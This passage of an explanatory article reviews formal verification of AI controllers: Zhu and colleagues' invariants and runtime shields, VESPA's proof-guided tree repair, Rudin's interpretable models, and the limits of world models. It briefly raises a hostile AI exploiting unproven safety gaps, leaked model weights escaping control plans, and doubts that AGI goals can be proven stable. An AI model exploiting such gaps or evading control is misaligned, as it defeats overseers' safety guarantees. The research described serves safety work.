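In harder problems, software has to search for the set. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, look for a polynomial E with these properties:

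E(s) > 0 for every unsafe situation s

E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting situation s

E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program leads from s to s′

The situations where E is zero or less then form an invariant. For the trolley, E = x² − 4 works.

Their method builds the surrogate and the proof together. The surrogate is a short program whose action is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The method runs this program, queries a neural controller on the situations that arise, and adjusts the weights to bring the program's actions closer to the controller's, with a heavy penalty for unsafe situations. If it cannot find an invariant, it shrinks the range of starting situations until it can. It then picks a starting situation outside the invariant and builds another program for it. The final surrogate switches between these programs, and one pendulum controller needed three. The procedure could in theory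 run forever, but it succeeded on all 15 control problems the researchers tried.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because even the largest computer has only finitely many states. A hostile AI might find such a violation. But the proof of a true property may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find a proof does not show that a system is unsafe.

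### A verified guard beside the network

The invariant also lets people keep the original network and restrict its actions. Zhu and colleagues run the verified program alongside the network as a "shield". Before each action, the shield predicts the situation the network's choice would lead to. If that situation is inside the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program's action replaces it.

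If the trolley is at 1 metre and the network outputs a move of +0.5, the guard allows it, because 1.5 is inside the invariant. If the network outputs +1.5, the guard substitutes the program's move of −1.5, because the network's move would take the trolley to 2.5 metres. That is within the trolley's limit, but the proof does not cover positions beyond 2 metres.

The researchers simulated each of the 15 problems 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps each time. The network alone broke the safety requirement at least once on eight of the problems, and the guard prevented every violation. The table shows six of the 15 problems, and its last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

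| | Failures of the network alone | Times the guard stepped in | Extra running time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
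| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guard added between 2% and 21% to the running time. When the program fully replaced the network, it took more steps to settle than the guarded network on all 15 problems, with a median increase of 36% and three and a half times as many steps for the self-driving car. These results suggest that full replacement can reduce performance, although the programs were very simple and a richer programming language might narrow the gap.

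A guard has a different weakness, in that it blocks only what the requirement forbids. Suppose the lender requires that nobody with an income below 40 gets a loan. A guard enforcing this would never block a decision, because the original already refuses all of these applicants, and the exception for incomes above 98 would remain. The simple surrogate drops the exception even if nobody knows it exists. Replacement can therefore remove both faults and useful behaviour that nobody has described.

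Removing the original from one company's computers does not remove copies held elsewhere. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a language model whose weights leaked within a week of its release to academic researchers. Their plan therefore needs hardware that will not run unproven code. They acknowledge that parts of the plan do not exist yet.

### VESPA

The proposal also needs a way to repair a surrogate that fails verification. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, use the failed proof itself to guide further training. Their policies are decision trees, and their loop has four steps:

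1. A verifier takes the whole range of starting situations as a box, with an interval for each variable. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces that each lead to a single action. The verifier uses a model of the environment to move each piece forward one step, then cuts it again.
2. If a piece reaches an unsafe situation, the verifier traces it back to an earlier region from which the policy was heading for failure.
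3. The tree trains further by trial and error, starting half of its practice runs in those regions.
4. The verifier checks the new tree, which replaces the old one only if the result is good enough. On CartPole, for instance, the new proof must cover at least as many steps.

The verifier rounds each piece outwards, so a piece can include situations that the policy never reaches. A verdict of "safe" is therefore a proof, but the verifier may also label a safe policy "unsafe".

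On CartPole, the policy earns a point for each step until the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its allowed area, up to 500 points. Before they ran the loop, König and colleagues verified six trees with near-maximal scores. VIPER had copied three from a neural network, and the other three had been trained directly as trees. None had a proof that covered 200 steps, and one had a proof that covered only 27.

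The researchers found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting situations, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of revealing the fault. VIPER's designers had verified their own CartPole tree for ten steps, and all six of these trees would have passed that check.

The loop started from 12 other directly trained trees, each in a full and a pruned version, with two runs per version. For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with only ordinary starting situations.

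| CartPole, average over 48 runs | Before | VESPA | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps covered by the proof | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Runs in which the verifier ran out of memory | – | 40 | 26 |

VESPA reached the same level in two rounds as the comparison loop did in ten. But the comparison loop made about three-quarters of VESPA's gain, so extra training and keeping the better trees account for much of the improvement. VESPA's lead may be larger than the table shows, because more of its runs ran out of memory and stopped early. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

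The drop in score shows that a repair can damage behaviour the requirement does not cover. König and colleagues suggest that the score fell because practice runs ended by step 200, while the score covers 500 steps. The comparison loop had the same limit but lost much less, so this is probably not the whole explanation. VESPA's median score was still 492, so at least half of the trees lost little and some lost a great deal.

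The results were better on MountainCarContinuous, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A tree counts as "safe" here if the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position, so the proof guarantees success at the task rather than protection from harm. None of the starting trees met this requirement. VESPA produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, and the average score rose from 84 to 92.

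The comparison loop succeeded in 46 runs and reached the same average score. In 11 pairs of runs only VESPA succeeded, and in 4 only the comparison loop did. Even if the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time, and the runs came from only six distinct trees. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training and verification together can produce a proven policy, but weak evidence that the counterexamples helped on this task.

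### Building a simple model from the start

The trees that VESPA repaired were trained on the task itself, so they were not surrogates. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the right approach whenever a decision seriously affects people's lives. She mainly criticises explaining a black box with a second model while the black box stays in use. She writes that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original unnecessary. Replacing the black box avoids this objection but doesn't explain why anyone should train one first.

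Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that three rules do equally well on data from a Florida county. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

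Short rules also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin's claim that simple models can match complex ones is strongest for records with meaningful features, such as age or number of offences, and she does not say that it always holds. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise to build and that finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem. The program that found these three rules, however, took less than a minute. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the user of a black box would have to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that this would rule out almost all black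 boxes for such decisions.

Research on controllers partly supports her. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) present SYMPOL, the method that trained VESPA's trees. They show that a policy can lose much of its performance when a trained network is converted into a tree. SYMPOL trains the tree directly, so it needs no conversion. Its trees average 50 nodes, compared with about 1,000 for VIPER's. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL also earned significantly higher rewards on several tasks than other methods of learning trees.

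But the three directly trained trees with near-maximal scores also lacked a proof of safety for 200 steps. SYMPOL still uses a full-sized neural network during training to estimate how good each situation is, and the tree learns from those estimates. The finished policy does not need the network.

### When copying still helps

Sometimes a simple program exists but direct training cannot find it. Zhu and colleagues looked for a program that would keep a pendulum upright using only actions between −1 and 1. Reinforcement learning and random search both failed to train one directly, despite many adjustments. A neural network learned the task much more easily, and by copying the network the researchers quickly found a one-line program that kept the pendulum upright within those limits. The racing programs described earlier also depended on a network to guide the search.

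Copying may also be the only option when the original system's training data is lost or secret, because the system's answers are then the best available record of what it learned. A company whose customers rely on its existing decisions may also want to keep most of them, including some that a newly trained model would make differently.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to raw images, sound and text, because they do not come with meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but thinks researchers can make parts of such models interpretable without losing accuracy. Copying a black-box model does not supply the missing features. VIPER's tree for Pong, for example, still needed other software to find the ball.

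A sensible builder would therefore first train a simple model directly, and copy a black box only if it did clearly better. One of Rudin's milder proposals would encourage this by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### A proof covers only the modelled world

A verified controller can still fail if the proof describes the environment wrongly. Suppose the trolley's motor is 40% stronger than its designer assumed, so that each move is 1.4 times as long as intended. The next position is then

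x′ = x − 1.4 · 1.5x = −1.1x

The distance from the centre now grows by 10% at each step, so a trolley that starts 1 metre away passes the 3-metre limit on step 12. The proof is correct, but it applies to a different motor.

When Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier than the one its network had trained on, the network broke the safety requirement 77 times. They computed a new guard in under ten minutes, and it prevented these failures, but they knew the new mass and could put it into the equations. Their method can also allow for disturbances, such as a bend in the road, if someone can state how large they may be.

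Dalrymple and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a safety guarantee. Such a guarantee needs a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two. The world model should cover every effect that matters for safety and overestimate the possibilities where it can.

A few equations are enough for CartPole. For a system that gives advice, the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice, and the specification might need a formal definition of causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say theorists have proposed such definitions, but that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm separately for each setting.

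*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove in advance that a real AGI will keep to its goals. He expects such a proof to work only for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computing. He also points out that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. VESPA's memory problems on CartPole suggest that the computing objection is the more pressing one.

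*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn their own world models in a form that software can verify, and correct them as conditions change. It cites early results for parts of this, including ways to measure how far a learned model departs from the real environment. But in a survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in its observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions and survive later updates. Anyone who verifies a policy against a learned world model therefore has to check the world model too.

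### From four variables to general-purpose models

The environments with successful proofs are tiny. MountainCarContinuous has two variables and CartPole has four, and VESPA's trees are at most seven tests deep. Even so, the verifier regularly ran out of memory on CartPole while using an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. Zhu and colleagues' method handled 18 variables, but with very simple programs. When they allowed more complex polynomials for the platoon of eight cars, the search found no invariant within two hours.

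General-purpose language models are far beyond this range, and no one has a readable surrogate for an entire one. The code that Hayes and colleagues put into GPT-2 replaced only a small part of the model. Verification would also need an exact requirement, like the inequality that limits the pole's angle, and nobody can state "gives no dangerous advice" that precisely.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest early projects that are much narrower than replacing a language model. One is to prove that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, a requirement they consider quite easy to specify. Tegmark said in 2025 that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal. In projects like these, AI helps write and verify ordinary software, so there may be no original system to copy.

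A surrogate is most likely to work as a replacement when the original has a narrow job, such as deciding on loans or steering a machine. A lender might use a general-purpose model both to decide on loans and to answer customers' letters. It could use a four-leaf decision tree for the loans instead and prove that the tree never approves an applicant with an income below 40, but it would still need the model for the letters.
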